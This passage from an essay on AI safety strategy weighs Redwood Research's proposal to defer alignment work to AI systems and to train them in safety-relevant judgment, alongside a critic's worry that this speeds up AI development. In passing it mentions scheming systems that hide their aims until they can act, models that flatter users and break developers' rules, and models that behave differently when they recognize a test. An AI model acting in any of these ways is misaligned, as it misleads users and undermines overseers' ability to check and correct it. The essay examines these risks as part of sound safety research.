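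AE Studio and its critics disagree most about whether alignment researchers can affect timelines. In a comment on the 2025 essay, AE Studio wrote that since capabilities are accelerating, it would be better for alignment to advance more than it otherwise would. A commenter replied, "Assuming that timelines are exogenous, I would completely agree—but they are not," meaning that alignment researchers can affect them. If timelines are fixed, a profitable safety technique improves safety without speeding up development. If they are not, the profit that persuades careless developers to adopt the technique also pays for their next model. AE Studio cannot rely on commercial adoption to improve safety and also assume that the profits won't affect the speed of development.

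### Making AI better at alignment research

The dispute is most practical when it concerns proposals to make AI systems better at the skills that alignment research requires. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny (2026) set out the most detailed case in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* They expect that AI developers will eventually find it uncompetitive, and then impossible, to check everything their systems do. Developers would then have to defer to AI systems, letting them do virtually all the work of aligning their successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Stastny consider this very risky if developers do it in a hurry and would much prefer more time, but their proposals are mainly for a world in which developers don't have that time.

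They hope that the first systems need not be perfect, because systems that are aligned, wise and competent enough will make their successors more so, and so on through later generations. To start this process as safely as possible, Greenblatt and Stastny want developers to hand over to the weakest systems that can do the job. Weaker systems are easier to supervise and less likely to be schemers, meaning systems that hide their real aims and behave well until they can act on them. But the job includes problems where nobody can easily check the answer, such as judging how much risk to accept, and AI companies have little commercial reason to train systems for those.

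They therefore want to bring forward the point at which AI can fully automate safety work, relative to the points at which it reaches more dangerous abilities. They suggest several ways to do it:

1. Train systems on tasks that call for similar judgment but can be scored, such as forecasting events or making decisions in games whose rules are partly unknown.
2. Collect human work and feedback on the difficult conceptual problems themselves, even though this is expensive.
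3. Find out by experiment which kinds of training carry over to the skills that safety work requires, and do more of them.

In most circumstances, they advise against making AI more useful in general, because that would clearly speed up AI progress. In the targeted work, they would like to avoid making dangerous abilities arrive sooner, but they concede that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable".

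The proposal may offer a way around Soares's chains. Greenblatt and Stastny imagine AI systems thinking at perhaps 50 times human speed, which would fit 25 years of serial thought into six months. They guess that well-prepared systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over competitors, such as a month, or about four years of thinking at that speed. If they are right, the chains matter much less than Soares feared. But the calculation assumes that the systems think as well as the best people about questions without clear answers, that their developers can trust them, and that the work consists of thinking rather than waiting for experiments.

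Whether the acceleration is worthwhile depends on how far it also speeds up dangerous abilities. The table uses invented dates, in months from now.

| Situation | AI can automate safety work | More dangerous abilities arrive | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 48 | 54 | 6 |
| The skill mostly serves safety | 43 | 52 | 9 |
| The skill serves both equally | 43 | 49 | 6 |
| The skill serves AI development more | 45 | 50 | 5 |

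In the second row, future safety researchers gain three months, while everyone whose work depends on calendar time loses two. In the third row, nobody gains time, and those people lose five months.

A critic on LessWrong argues that the third row is a serious possibility. Current systems have poor judgment about what to believe, handle messy conceptual problems badly and are unreliable when there is no correct answer to check against. These faults hold back AI development as well as alignment research, since choosing a promising experiment takes judgment. Improving one skill also tends to improve others. Asking a model to think step by step seemed like a harmless way to get more careful answers, and it helped lead to today's reasoning models. Researchers have also found that training on logic puzzles can improve scores on unrelated mathematics tests. It may be impossible to teach a model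 even a narrow skill like philosophy without improving how it reasons about messy problems in general.

The critic's second concern is that shorter timelines leave people less time to campaign for a pause in AI development, raise money for a new alignment technique, or build methods for verifying how others use computing power. Better AI would not make up for the time pause campaigners lose, because the labs would have the best models and the most computing power, and would presumably use them to lobby against a pause.

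The critic also doubts that a lack of ability prevents a handover. Models still flatter users and break their developers' rules, so people couldn't trust them with alignment research even if they were good at it. The critic expects that ability will probably arrive anyway, through larger models or the labs' own efforts. Greenblatt and Stastny partly agree. They think that for a careful developer with months to spare, most of the remaining danger would come from scheming, which their proposal sets aside as a separate problem. But on the path they consider most likely, they attribute somewhat more of the risk to systems that are not aligned, wise or competent enough. Better judgment could also reduce scheming indirectly, by letting a developer hand over to a weaker system.

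Supporters sometimes reply that the spillover hardly matters, because companies have already spent billions on capabilities and outsiders are unlikely to add much. The critic thinks this answer conflicts with the reason for doing the work. One cannot believe all of the following:

- Outsiders can make real progress on the skills that alignment research needs, because companies have neglected them.
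- Those skills overlap with the ones that AI development needs.
- Outsiders cannot speed up AI development, because companies have already found all the easy improvements.

A researcher who makes real progress on a skill that AI developers also need has found an easy improvement that the developers missed. Most supporters would have to stop claiming that developers need these skills, and say that companies neglect them because the skills do little for AI development. This position is coherent, and Greenblatt and Stastny give some reason to believe it, since companies concentrate on skills that they can measure quickly and sell. But a company may neglect a very useful skill because it is hard to measure. Overlap is also a matter of degree, so the objection is strongest against people who call the spillover negligible, and weaker against Greenblatt and Stastny, who call it a drawback.

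The benefit also depends on what the leading company does with the improved skill. If it hands over to a smaller, safer model earlier than it otherwise would have, the world gains. If it keeps training until a fixed date, its model will be better at planning, which doesn't help if the model is a schemer. If it never lets AI systems work without human checks, those checks will remain the bottleneck however good the systems' judgment becomes. Greenblatt and Stastny worry about companies that keep scaling up capabilities "with safety as a possible excuse" while putting off the work that a handover would require.

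Some of this could be tested on small models. Researchers could train one on conceptual problems, such as finding the flaw in a philosophical argument, and measure how much it improved at safety research and at AI development tasks, such as predicting which training method would work best. The critic does not claim to be sure that the work is harmful, and would be more open to it if someone showed that a narrow skill can improve without a more general mechanism behind it. For now, the critic prefers problems with less spillover, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognize a test. The critic asks anyone who pursues the riskier work to submit it to hostile review and decide in advance how to handle a dangerous result.
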